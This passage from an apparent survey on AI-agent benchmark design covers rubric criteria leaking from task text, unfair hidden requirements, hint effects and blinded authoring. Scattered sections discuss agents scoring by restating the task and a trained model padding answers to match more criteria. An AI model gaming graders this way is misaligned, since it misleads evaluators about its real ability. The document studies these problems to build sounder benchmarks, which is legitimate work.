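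One weakness of the comparison is that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose verdicts determine all eight rates, also wrote PaperGym's criteria. Those criteria may differ from the others in style or detail in ways that affect its verdicts. Repeating the comparison with a second judge model, or with human verdicts on a sample of criteria, would show how much of the gap remains.

The judge also reads each criterion before deciding whether it could be inferred from the task text, and many requirements look obvious in hindsight. A reader who sees "compares the new method with a simpler one" may agree that any good plan would do that, but might not have thought of it from the question alone. This could raise the share of criteria judged inferable in every dataset. A harder test would hide the rubric, have a model predict the criteria from the task text, and count the matches.

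It is also unclear how strictly the judge applied "directly inferred". For each PaperGym question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash drafted ten candidate criteria from the question alone and ten more from the question and the reference answer. The team then merged the lists, removed duplicates and kept the ten most important criteria. Since half the candidates came from the question alone, a rate of 3.73% is surprisingly low. Wang, Lu and colleagues attribute it to the ranking step, which favours criteria that reflect the reference answer. The judge may also have returned "Yes" only when the question more or less stated the criterion, which would leave out useful criteria that a model with knowledge of the field can derive from the question.

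### Leakage in the invoice task

Suppose the invoice task text reads: "Find out how much the supplier has overcharged. Compare prices with the contract cap and check for duplicate invoices. Write a short report that gives the total and recommends disputing any overcharges." This version is slightly more explicit than the earlier one, which asked only for "a recommendation". The rubric is unchanged:

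| Criterion | Points | Inferable from the task text? |
|---|---|---|
| States the total overcharge of $4,180 | 3 | No |
| Names invoice 1147 as a duplicate | 2 | No |
| Says that prices were checked against the contract cap | 2 | Yes |
| Says that duplicates were looked for | 1 | Yes |
| Recommends disputing the overcharges | 2 | Yes |

Three of the five criteria leak, so the leakage rate is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. Together they are worth 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 of the 10 points, or 50%. The leakage rate ignores weights, so builders should calculate both figures. If the $4,180 criterion were worth 13 points instead of 3, the leakage rate would still be 60%, but the leaked criteria would be worth a quarter of the total.

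With the earlier wording, the fifth criterion is a borderline case because the text asks for a recommendation but doesn't say which one. A strict judge might decide that only two criteria leak, a rate of 40%. A more practical judge would count the fifth as well, since there is little else to recommend to a company that has been overcharged. Builders who compare leakage rates therefore need to apply the same standard each time.

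A small hint can do more damage than all the general instructions. If the builders add "pay particular attention to invoice 1147 when you check for duplicates", they also give away the second criterion. This raises the leakage rate to 80% and lets an agent earn 7 points without opening any files.

### Knowing the requirement without knowing the answer

Builders should distinguish between criteria that an agent can infer from the task text and criteria that it can meet just by restating that text. An agent can infer from the text that the first criterion requires a total, but it still has to find the correct figure, $4,180.

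*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark based on professional spreadsheets, has many criteria that a model can't meet just by guessing what will be graded. Its 70 tasks have 791 criteria, and those about values state the expected value. In 39 tasks, one criterion requires every item in a set and another forbids extra items. A model can easily guess that a list should be complete and contain no wrong items, but it still has to find the right ones.

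An agent can meet a criterion that requires a specific value without doing the work if the value is easy to guess. Suppose a criterion in the invoice task required the report to say that the supplier had broken the contract. The task text wouldn't say so, but an agent that guessed it would probably be right, since the builders are unlikely to have written the task around a supplier that did nothing wrong.

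Some criteria leak completely without creating a shortcut. If the task text asks for the relevant contract clause next to each overcharge, and a criterion checks that each clause is the correct one, the agent knows exactly what will be graded but still has to read the contract. A high leakage rate is therefore a reason to inspect a rubric, but it doesn't show how many points an agent can get without doing the work.

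Results from Wang, Lu and colleagues support this distinction. They tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on several of the datasets before training it. On ResearchPlanGen-ML, where 31.29% of the criteria leak, it scored only 4.89 out of 100. It should have scored around 31 if models met leaked criteria automatically. On ResearchQA, where fewer criteria leak (19.22%), it scored 55.14. Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that a model can raise its reward by paraphrasing the question, but they didn't test how paraphrases would score.

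How a judge treats vague statements probably matters a great deal here. During training, PaperGym told its judge to give no credit for vague or generic content, and to reject plans that claim to handle a problem without doing so. Under those instructions, a plan that only repeats "the method should be efficient" should earn nothing, even if efficiency is in both the question and the rubric.

An answer that only restates the task can also pass a criterion that the task text doesn't give away. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to name invoice 1147, and the task text never reveals that number. If a lenient judge accepts "duplicate invoices were found", the builders could not have detected the problem from the leakage rate.

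KWBench has five mandatory criteria per task, and a submission that fails any of them scores zero. Maloo's design rules allow only one of the five to be an easy check, such as a fact copied from the files. Under these rules, a response that only restates the task should fail most of the mandatory criteria. The invoice rubric fails this standard, since a restatement meets three of its five criteria. Builders can check their own rubrics by running an agent without the task's files.

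A low leakage rate doesn't rule out other shortcuts. PaperGym trained a small model against its low-leakage rubrics, and the model wrote longer answers to match more criteria. Judges preferred its plans to the original model's for scientific soundness 62.1% of the time, down from 72.0% before the final stage of training.

### What a disclosed solution path is worth

Task text can also give away how to do the work. An agent that follows a disclosed method may produce a correct result and deserve its score, so this differs from a restatement pass. It is still a problem for task validity, because the benchmark no longer measures whether the agent could have found the method itself. Two experiments on agents show how much such information can change a score. Neither used an ordinary rubric that adds up points for statements in a report, so the gains reflect better work, not just better wording.

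Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, introduce Trainee-Bench, in which an agent plays an intern at a simulated company. Automated checks award partial credit for completed steps. In one task, the agent receives a map of where a product's target customers live and a list of advertising channels. It has to choose the channels that reach the most people within a budget. The team ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with no hint, with each of two hints separately, and with both:

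| Information added to the task | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Correct population data | 0.62 |
| Suitable algorithm | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The first hint gave the agent the figures it would otherwise have had to read from the map. The second was to treat the task as a knapsack problem, in which a solver picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. With only the second hint, the agent applied the right method to its own incorrect population figures. Its final answer was wrong, but it scored 0.85. The hint about method therefore raised the score by 0.54 points.

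More information doesn't always help. In another task, the agent had to plan a team event, and its score rose from 0.17 to 0.72 when Fu and colleagues gave it the valid dates and the necessary files. Explaining which data to use and then describing the full strategy didn't raise the score further, because the agent still made calculation mistakes. Across the difficult tasks, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. Fu and colleagues report one score per condition and don't give the number of runs, so the exact gains are uncertain. A current model might also gain less, since it would be more likely to recognise a knapsack problem on its own.

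Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, tested a longer hint on much newer models. They first put GPT-6.1 Sol in charge of two people in Cairo and gave it 7,000 Egyptian pounds to spend on making as many USB desk lamps as possible, and it built two lamps. They then recreated the first two of its five shifts in a simulated city, where the score is the number of working lamps that reach the client on time. A language model decides which lamps count, using a written standard and the simulator's records.

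In half of the trials, Ahmed and Khalil added a one-page note "left by a previous project manager" to the task text. The note says where to buy parts, how to run a 12-volt light from a USB port and who can do the wiring. It also warns that earlier managers rejected good stands as too expensive and ordered the wiring too late. They included the note partly to show that the task was possible.

They tested two agents on five versions of the city, which differ in details such as shops' stock. GPT-6.1 Sol had one trial per version in each condition, and Claude Opus 5.5 had three:

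| Agent | Trials per condition | Mean lamps without the note (95% interval) | Mean lamps with the note (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 1.0 (0.0 to 2.6) | 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2.2 (1.3 to 2.9) | 4.6 (2.0 to 7.2) |

Five trials per condition is a small sample, but the result for Sol is hard to dismiss as luck. Sol built more lamps with the note in every version of the city, as it had in two earlier rounds on older versions of the simulator. One known error does favour the note's plan: the simulated electricians always finished the wiring on time, unlike the real ones. When Ahmed and Khalil estimated the effect of realistic delays, the trials with the note lost about 0.04 lamps each. Delays of about two hours on the day of collection would have meant 1.2 to 2.3 fewer lamps, which still leaves most of Sol's gain.

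The gain for Opus is less certain. In the first of its three rounds, it averaged 1.6 lamps both with and without the note. The note says that stands are scarce but not which other districts sell them, and Opus often stopped searching too soon. Ahmed and Khalil had also revised the note to address Sol's mistakes, so it may have covered problems that were less relevant to Opus.

That difference matters to anyone who uses a benchmark to compare agents, because one page of task text changed which agent looked better. Without the note, Opus delivered slightly more lamps than Sol, although the gap is small enough to be chance. With it, Sol delivered twice as many as Opus. The two agents ran in different software, which may explain part of Sol's lead.

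## Separating the task from the grading criteria

Benchmark builders can reduce leakage by cutting the task text, but they can cut too much. If a rubric requires something the agent could not have known about, good work fails and the score stops measuring ability. This is the main objection to withholding grading criteria from agents, and audits of existing benchmarks suggest that the problem is common.

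SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench problems that expert engineers had screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of them, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced details that a correct repair didn't need, and in 18.8% they covered features that the description never mentioned. One problem's tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description doesn't contain that name, so an agent that fixes the fault but calls its function something else fails. Another problem's tests cover three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but its description mentions only one of them.

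Unfair requirements don't affect all models equally. One task needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software under repair. A hidden requirement can therefore reward a model for having seen the solution in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. OpenAI counts a task text as underspecified only if it omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. To apply that definition, OpenAI gave its reviewing agents access to each task's code, because a reader can often resolve an ambiguity in the task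 text by studying nearby files.

Graders also reject valid work in browsers and desktop applications. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them (10.7%), the agent had completed the task. One WebArena agent, for example, correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books, but the benchmark's answer matching rejected the list. Another seven runs (4.7%) failed because the task was broken. In one, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

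These rates are approximate. Two language models and two groups of people reviewed the same 104 runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed. The share of runs blamed on the grader or the task ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on who reviewed them. The audit also covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often the same graders pass bad work.

Dong and colleagues recommend that graders "score the task that was stated". A grader should accept every solution that fits the task text and check every limit the text sets. This also helps prevent shortcuts, because a grader that checks only the finished file gives credit to agents that ignored a method the text required.

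The benchmarks in these audits use programmed checks, but rubric authors can make the same mistakes. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) warns against requiring deliverables that the request doesn't ask for, assuming a country or audience it doesn't mention, or insisting on one tool when others would do. For example, a rubric for a program that reads CSV files shouldn't require the pandas library unless the request does.

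### Withholding answers but not requirements

In most of these cases, the agent did not know what the grader required. Not knowing the answer is different, because finding the answer is the task. An exam can fairly withhold the solution to a problem, but not the instruction to show the working if the working earns marks. Builders can meet the fairness objection by deciding where each piece of information belongs:

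| Place | What belongs there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | Goal, deliverable, format, limits | The agent can't learn these anywhere else |
| Environment | Records, rules and facts needed for the work | Finding them is part of the ability being measured |
| Grader only | Expected values, diagnostic findings, solution steps | The agent should produce these itself |

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. For each one, the agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities and say which parts are out of scope. The agent has to work out from the paper what to reproduce. Only the judge receives the rubric and, where the PaperBench team thought it necessary, a second addendum of reference information.

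The task text should specify the output format because a grader may not find or accept an answer in the wrong form. APEX-Agents (Vidgen et al.) attaches a "grading target" to each criterion, which records the type of output requested in the task text, such as a message or a document. The criterion then can't require a spreadsheet from an agent that was told to write a message.

A task's question belongs in the prompt and its expected values in the rubric. The authoring rules of *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, reject the criterion "Calculates the length of side AB" in favour of one that adds the answer, 12 metres. They also require that a model be able to meet each criterion based on the prompt.

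A correct reference solution also contains choices that belong in none of the three places, such as function names, file layouts and coding habits that nobody requested. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which re-examines code that had passed its benchmark's tests, separates requirements that the task states, requirements that follow from the task and the software's documented behaviour, and incidental choices in the reference solution. An agent has to meet only the first two.

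Yao and colleagues describe a borderline case in which agents must write a program that accepts an output destination written as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, with a colon before the file path. The reference solution also handles paths that themselves contain a colon, but many agents' programs don't. Because the task text never makes this requirement clear, Yao and colleagues report a fault in the text and don't count the failures against the agents.

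The method uses two conditions to keep new tests fair. A test must check something that the task requires, and the reference solution must pass it. A test based on the task text alone might expect the wrong result, while one based on the reference solution alone might penalise an agent for a different but valid choice. Even under both conditions, the method rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of the 4,487 runs that had passed the original tests in five coding benchmarks. Language models wrote the tests and decided which were fair, so the exact figure depends on how the models interpreted each task. Still, the result suggests that a grader can be fair to agents and much stricter than the original tests.

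Rubric authors can check the same two conditions by tracing every criterion back to the task text and then grading the reference answer. Vidgen and colleagues had experts grade the reference answer by hand for each APEX-Agents task.

### The invoice task, rewritten

The most explicit version of the invoice text told the agent to compare prices with the contract cap, check for duplicates and recommend disputing any overcharges. Sorting the information moves most of that out of the text:

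| Information | Place |
|---|---|
| Compare what the supplier billed with what the company owes | Task text |
| Write a one-page report with amounts, invoice numbers and a recommendation | Task text |
| Leave the files unchanged and don't contact the supplier | Task text |
| The price cap in the contract | Environment |
| The prices and delivery numbers on the invoices | Environment |
| The $4,180 total | Grader only |
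| Invoice 1147 bills a second time for the same delivery | Grader only |
| Compare prices with the cap and match delivery numbers | Grader only |
| The company should dispute the overcharges | Grader only |

The new task text could read:

> The folder contains 40 invoices from one supplier and the contract that covers them. Compare the amount the supplier has billed with the amount the company owes. Write a report of no more than one page for the finance manager and save it in the folder as report.txt. State any difference in dollars, give the invoice number and amount for each item that contributes to it, and recommend what the company should do. Do not change the existing files or contact the supplier.

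This wording doesn't mention a cap, duplicates or overcharging. The agent has to find the cap in the contract and think to check for duplicates on its own. This is fair to expect because a company doesn't owe money twice for one delivery, so the comparison already covers duplicates. The old wording was less clear about duplicates, because a reader could take "overcharged" to mean only prices above the cap and leave the duplicate out of the total.

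The new text gives the agent more information in one respect. The old rubric awarded 2 points for naming invoice 1147, but the agent was asked only for a total and a recommendation. An agent that found the duplicate and included it in the total could lose those points because it hadn't been asked for invoice numbers.

The rubric has to change along with the text. Two criteria, worth 3 points in total, require the report to say that the agent checked prices and looked for duplicates. The new text doesn't tell agents to describe their method, so an agent that found every error could lose 3 points for omitting that description. If the builders drop both criteria, 7 points remain. The two-sentence report, which recommends a dispute without opening any files, now scores 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29, instead of 0.5. The honest report with the wrong total scores 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57, instead of 0.7. The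 gap widens from 0.2 to about 0.29, but the agent that did no work still gets 2 points, because the recommendation is still easy to guess when the text omits it.

### What an agent can be expected to discover

Task authors easily misjudge what an agent can find out, because they already know the answer. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes this problem after more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In one example, invoices contain typing errors, and the task author's solution looks for near-matches using Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. The task author also chose the errors, and could just as easily have chosen some that this method misses, so the solution is not the fair investigation it may appear to be.

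Bercovich therefore reads the reference solution for signs of inside knowledge. A fair solution runs commands that reveal the fault before fixing it. One that goes straight to the fix may depend on facts an agent couldn't have found. In the invoice task, the reference solution should read the contract, compare every price with the cap and match delivery numbers across all 40 invoices. If it opens invoice 1147 first, the builders haven't shown that anyone could find the duplicate without being told.

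Task authors can also give away too much. Bercovich argues that many of them write tasks as they would write prompts, with steps, warnings and examples that help the agent succeed. He recommends a short description of the end result that is complete enough for an agent that follows it to pass the tests. He also advises against long formatting rules, because failing over a stray dollar sign shows little about whether an agent can do the work. This advice is based on one reviewer's experience rather than an experiment, and Bercovich admits to having stronger views on brevity than most Terminal-Bench reviewers.

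Some requirements, such as checking for duplicate invoices, come from general knowledge of the work. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma et al.) includes implicit criteria for points that "a well-informed person would expect" without a direct request. It is hard to tell which expectations are common and which are only the author's.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, developed safeguards for keeping the task separate from the grading criteria in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The rubric also requires mono audio, which sends the full sound to both earbuds, and a balance setting near the centre. The request mentions neither, but the agent can see in the phone's settings that mono audio is off and the balance is far to the right, at 0.85 on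 a scale from 0 to 1. Turning on mono audio pauses the podcast, and the agent has to notice this and restart it.

Two independent experts review each scenario before it enters the benchmark. They check that an agent can discover the requirements without tricks, that the expectations aren't peculiar to the author, and that every criterion has a clear pass condition. Both must agree to keep the scenario. At least one leading model must then meet every criterion, which is good evidence that the available information is enough.

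Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or lower on it. This second condition makes the benchmark harder but not fairer. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios, but because the scenarios were selected for difficulty, this figure is a poor estimate of how often agents miss what users want in everyday requests.

Reasonable people may still disagree with a criterion that passes review. A user with weaker hearing in one ear might have set the balance to 0.85 on purpose, and the agent in this benchmark can't ask. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes a simulated user whom the agent can question. Each session starts with a short request and a list of hidden intents. The agent can infer these intents or ask about them, and the simulated user tracks which ones the agent inferred and which the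 user provided. Builders can leave more out of the task text when the agent can ask questions.

Benchmark designers can also measure how much a missing detail matters. *AM-Bench* (2026) has 48 fully specified tasks and six incomplete versions of each, and it grades all seven against the same intended result. If agents do worse on an incomplete version, the missing information was useful. If they also had no way to recover it, the drop reflects a fault in the task rather than weak agents.

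### PaperGym's construction, step by step

Sorting by hand depends on each author's judgement. PaperGym, whose single-answer datasets had the lowest leakage rates in the earlier comparison, does much of the sorting automatically. Wang, Lu and colleagues build each item in five steps:

1. **Split the paper.** A large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, goes through the paper section by section and extracts whatever concerns the research goal, the background, the method or the experimental design. It then merges the extracts into one summary for each of the four parts, leaving out numerical results.
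2. **Write the question.** The same model receives only the goal and the background. It writes a paragraph that describes the unsolved problem and the limits of existing approaches.
3. **Write the reference answer.** The model now receives the method and the experimental design, along with the question, and describes the paper's solution without adding anything to it.
4. **Generate criteria.** DeepSeek-V4-Flash drafts twenty yes-or-no candidates, half of them from the question alone. For the other half, its instructions rule out minor details of the reference answer, because other approaches may also be valid.
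5. **Merge, rank and filter.** Among duplicates, the same model keeps the most specific version. It then ranks the criteria by their importance to the reference answer and keeps the top ten.

Wang, Lu and colleagues say that the question and answer come from disjoint sections of the paper, but the separation is less strict than that, because in the first step the model looks for all four kinds of information in every section. A paper's introduction usually summarises its method, so the model has to put each sentence in the right category. The model's instructions forbid it to describe the paper's solution in the background summary, and the low leakage rates suggest that this mostly works.

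Whether a piece of information belongs in the task or in the grading criteria also depends on the ability the benchmark measures. In PaperGym-Innov, which tests whether a model can propose a method, only the grader has the paper's method. In PaperGym-Design, the question includes the method, and the model must design an experiment to test it.

PaperGym has no environment in which a model could discover anything, so the fairness objection applies again. A research problem can have many good solutions, but the rubric comes largely from one paper's solution. Among six large general-purpose models, the highest scores were 36.59 out of 100 on PaperGym-Innov and 39.63 on PaperGym-Design. The problems may be hard, or some criteria may require choices that a good plan could make differently, and the scores alone can't show which. Experts could help by grading a sound plan that differs from the paper's.

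*SLR-Eval* (2026) separates the task from the grading criteria in a similar way. Its 58 tasks come from open-source software projects in which contributors propose a major change and experts then review the design in public. The agent receives the first proposal, along with the code and earlier proposals as they stood when that proposal was made, and has to find weaknesses and suggest revisions. The 1,726 criteria come from the later review, which the agent never sees.

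In one task, the proposal concerns Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. Some programs have several parts that must all run at once, each on its own graphics processor. Under the proposal, Kubernetes would reserve processors for these parts one at a time. Two programs that each need four processors could therefore reserve two each on a four-processor system and wait for each other indefinitely. The reviewers pointed out this problem, which an agent can work out from the proposal. They also objected to letting each program set its own waiting time, since Kubernetes leaves control of shared resources to administrators. To raise that objection, an agent has to know or find out how the project makes such decisions.

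Experts don't notice every flaw, so the *SLR-Eval* judges neither reward nor penalise a criticism that has no match in the review. They deduct points only for statements that contradict the review, which discourages random guessing. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1, and all 23 agents failed the same 35.6% of the criteria. Some of those criteria probably require hard reasoning. Others may depend on something the reviewers knew but didn't write down in the material the agent received, so they should get the same check for inside knowledge that Bercovich applies to reference solutions.

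### Did lower leakage improve training?

Wang, Lu and colleagues also tested how the source of the criteria affects training. They ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 200 steps with criteria from the question alone, with answer-grounded criteria (those written from the question and the reference answer), or with the full pipeline, which combines both. The scores show how well the resulting plans met the test criteria, out of 100:

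| Criteria used in training | PaperGym-Innov | PaperGym-Design |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 10.76 | 8.58 |
| From the question alone | 13.19 | 10.24 |
| Answer-grounded | 12.29 | 9.34 |
| Both sources combined | 14.16 | 10.45 |

The combined criteria worked best and came from a pipeline with low leakage, but the ablation doesn't show that low leakage caused the gain. Wang, Lu and colleagues don't report leakage rates for the two single-source versions, so we can't compare leakage with scores. If low leakage raised scores, we'd expect the worst results from criteria written from the question alone, which probably leak the most because their author saw nothing else. Yet they beat the answer-grounded criteria by 0.90 points on both tests.

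The training method makes the result even less informative about leakage. The ablation used distillation, in which one copy of the model sees the criteria and a second copy learns to imitate the first copy's predictions without seeing the criteria. The second copy earns no reward for meeting a criterion, so it can't raise its reward by paraphrasing the question. Leakage might still make the training less useful in a different way, because a leaked criterion gives the first copy little new information.

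The combined version may also lead because DeepSeek-V4-Flash could choose the ten most important criteria from up to twenty candidates, while each single source supplied only ten. Better selection could have raised the scores regardless of the leakage rate. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the criteria instead, the scores fell to 12.16 and 9.27, slightly below both single-source versions.

Some of the differences may be noise. The team reports one score per version without error margins, and on PaperGym-Design the combined criteria beat the question-only criteria by just 0.21 points. The test criteria also came from variants of the same pipeline, which could favour a model trained on the pipeline's full output.

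A comparison between datasets has similar problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained one copy of the small model on PaperGym and another on RubricHub Science, which has a higher leakage rate. Judges then compared research plans from both copies and the untrained model. The PaperGym copy had the best plan in 58.1% of comparisons, the RubricHub copy in 28.2% and the untrained model in 13.7%. But PaperGym consists of research-planning tasks, while RubricHub Science consists of science questions, so the PaperGym copy had already practised the kind of task used in the comparison.

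A direct test would replace a known share of the criteria with ones that restate the question, while keeping the questions, the number of criteria and the model that writes them the same. Researchers would then train models with the criteria as the reward and have experts judge the models' plans without seeing the rubrics. If rubric scores rose with the share of restated criteria but the experts' ratings didn't, paraphrasing the question would be a likely explanation.

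## Blinded authoring and independent review

A single author who knows the answers can put hints in the task text without noticing, even after deciding which information to leave out. Blinded authoring divides the work so that the writers of tasks, criteria or solutions can't see specified parts of each other's work. Independent review adds reviewers who had no part in the writing.

### Who sees what

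The protocol below starts with a short brief that states the goal, the deliverable and any limits. For the invoice task, the brief would say that the finance manager needs a one-page report comparing what the supplier billed with what the company owes.

| Role | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Task writer | Brief, environment | Criteria, expected values |
| Criterion writer | Brief, environment | Task text, submissions from the agents being tested |
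| Independent solver | Task text, environment | Criteria, expected values |
| Reviewer | Task text, environment, criteria, solver's result | Other reviewers' verdicts, agents' scores |
| Adjudicator | Everything the reviewers saw, plus their reasons | Reviewers' names, agents' scores |
| Judge | Task text, criteria, submission and its evidence | Which agent produced the submission |

This protocol is a synthesis, not an established standard. Most of its parts have a precedent in some benchmark, but no benchmark discussed here uses all of them.

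A task writer who can't see the criteria can't turn them into instructions. But the task text may then omit something the criteria require, such as a request for invoice numbers, or ask a question that can't be answered from the files.

The **criterion writer** works out the expected values from the files without seeing the task text. The writer therefore can't borrow its phrases, and a report is less likely to pass by restating the task. *DAComp* (2025) similarly requires whoever finalises a rubric for its data-analysis tasks to run the complete analysis themselves first. However, hiding the task text means the criteria may not fit the task. For example, the writer might award points for delivery numbers when the text asks only for invoice numbers, and a good report would then lose points.

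Hiding the agents' submissions from the rubric writer prevents the writer from shaping the criteria around what one agent happened to do. For this reason, *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, fixes each rubric before evaluating any system's output. But the writer then can't learn from the mistakes agents actually make.

An independent solver tests whether the task text and files are enough to reach the expected result. If the solver's total for the invoice task isn't $4,180, the expected value is wrong, the task is unclear or the solver made a mistake. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, a solver answers questions that the builders have repaired, without seeing the stored answers. This check requires a second full attempt at the work, which would take about five hours for a typical BankerToolBench task.

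Two reviewers who work separately can't sway each other, and hiding the agents' scores stops them from keeping a faulty criterion just because it makes the benchmark harder. The reviewers must also catch the mismatches that blinding the writers creates. Since they see the criteria, any requirement may look obvious in hindsight. They can reduce this problem by reading the task text before seeing the criteria and noting what they would expect a grader to check. The adjudicator settles disagreements but adds little protection against errors that both reviewers missed.

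Hiding which agent wrote a submission gives the judge less chance to favour that agent, although a model used as the judge may still recognise its own style.

Few teams can spare six people for each task. A team with only two per task will probably benefit most if one person writes the task and the other solves it before seeing any expected values.

### Evidence on blinding the criterion writer

Hiding the task text from the criterion writer is the least tested part of the protocol. A short search of research on AI and educational testing found no controlled comparison of blinded and unblinded item writing by people.

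Studies in related fields have applied blinding to other roles. *Can AI Write MCQs?* hid from raters whether ChatGPT or a teacher had written each of 50 nursing questions, but it did not blind the writers. *An overview of methodological approaches in systematic reviews* covers research on blinding people who rate medical studies for risk of bias. Individual comparisons of blinded and unblinded raters gave inconsistent results, and the pooled results showed no difference. Builders therefore can't assume that blinding will help, and it has definite drawbacks.

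Experiments with language models as criterion writers mostly show that rubrics are worse when the writer has too little information. *RubricCraft* (2026) compared two kinds of rubric for spreadsheet tasks, both written and applied by the same model. The model passed 42.6% of wrong outputs when it wrote the rubrics from the task text alone, and 29.5% when it also saw several attempted solutions. With the second kind of rubric, it didn't fail any output that the benchmark's own checker accepted. The model saw the task text in both cases, so the comparison doesn't test the restriction in the protocol. It does suggest that criterion writers should study trial attempts, which could come from agents that the benchmark won't rank.

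*Agentic CLEAR* (2026) describes a more serious failure. A model wrote rubrics from task descriptions in τ²-bench, where the agent should refuse many customer requests. This wasn't clear from the descriptions, so the rubrics gave credit for doing what the customer wanted. A criterion writer who had read the company's policies could have avoided the mistake, so the protocol gives criterion writers access to the whole environment.

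*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics from a model that had seen the reference text with rubrics from one that hadn't. The tasks were to write sections of scientific papers and didn't involve agents. On papers set aside for validation, GPT-5.6 scored the human-written section above a model's version by 1.79 points with the blind rubrics and by 2.49 with the rubrics informed by the reference. A rubric based on one text will favour that text, including any features that don't matter, so the wider gap doesn't mean that the informed rubrics were better.

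### A company built before its tasks

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) separated the task from its environment by building the environment first. They took historical records donated by a real company, removed identifying details, and turned the records into a pharmaceutical company called PharmaCo. An agent takes the place of one of six employees on a fixed date and sees only what that employee could have seen by then. For two of the six, that is 775 files, only a few of which matter to any one task.

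Each of the eight tasks comes from an event in the company's history, such as a supplier change or a shelf-life assessment. Two experts with over ten years in the industry each wrote up the events as tasks, then merged their versions. Hua and Lian wrote the 72 criteria from the outcomes of the real events, which makes the criteria less likely to merely repeat the task text.

The same two experts then revised any criterion that didn't reflect how a professional would do the work. Two other reviewers, who saw neither the agents' outputs nor the files the experts had chosen, judged whether the employee's view held enough evidence for each criterion. An adjudicator settled their disagreements, and separate experts audited the judge's marks. Nobody reviewed their own work, and everyone received a fixed rate regardless of the agents' performance or the review results.

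Hua and Lian's process has strong independent review, but its authoring is only partly blinded because the people who wrote the tasks also revised the criteria. The experts also read outputs from trial runs to refine the criteria, although they didn't know which model had produced them. Hua and Lian excluded those runs from the results and finalized the rubrics before the measured runs began.

They also measured what happens when the person who chooses the files knows the task. Each expert picked existing files for every task, as builders of other benchmarks do, and the median selection was nine. Three agents then did the same tasks with either an expert's selection or everything the employee could see, for a total of 192 runs:

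| Measure | Expert's selection | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read enough evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The experts' selections raised scores mainly because they left agents with less searching to do. Once agents had found the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions. A builder can therefore do part of a task for the agent by choosing which files to include, even if the task text contains no hints. The selections also narrowed the gaps between agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points when both had to search the full set of files, but by only 7.7 with the experts' selections.

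The 8.7-point gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6, because it comes from eight tasks at one company. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average.

The study cost about $18,000, of which about $13,000 paid for 110 hours of expert work. That includes choosing the files and checking the experiment's results, so a benchmark with the same review process but no experiment would cost less per task.

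### Review without blinding

Sharma and colleagues had people do all the writing and review for ResearchRubrics. One person drafted a task and its rubric, a second gave feedback until both were acceptable, and a third reviewed them independently and made final changes. No language model drafted any criteria, because people who only check a model's draft may anchor on it and overlook what it leaves out. The 101 tasks took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours each. The team uses "experts" to mean skilled task designers with a strong science or engineering background, not specialists in each subject.

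None of the three is blinded. In the team's example, the first draft of the task is only a question about whether social media is good or bad, while a criterion checks whether the answer covers different subjects such as politics. The second person rewrites both, and the task now includes "different areas, like mental health and politics". The final task is to analyze key domains, and the criterion requires at least five. These changes make the rubric fairer, since the task now states what the rubric requires. They also show how easily a criterion's content moves into the task text when the same person edits both.

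The team also had a language model rewrite and expand the criteria, and the judge's agreement with human markers fell from a macro-F1 of 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. This is evidence against automatic rewriting, but it doesn't show that people write better first drafts.

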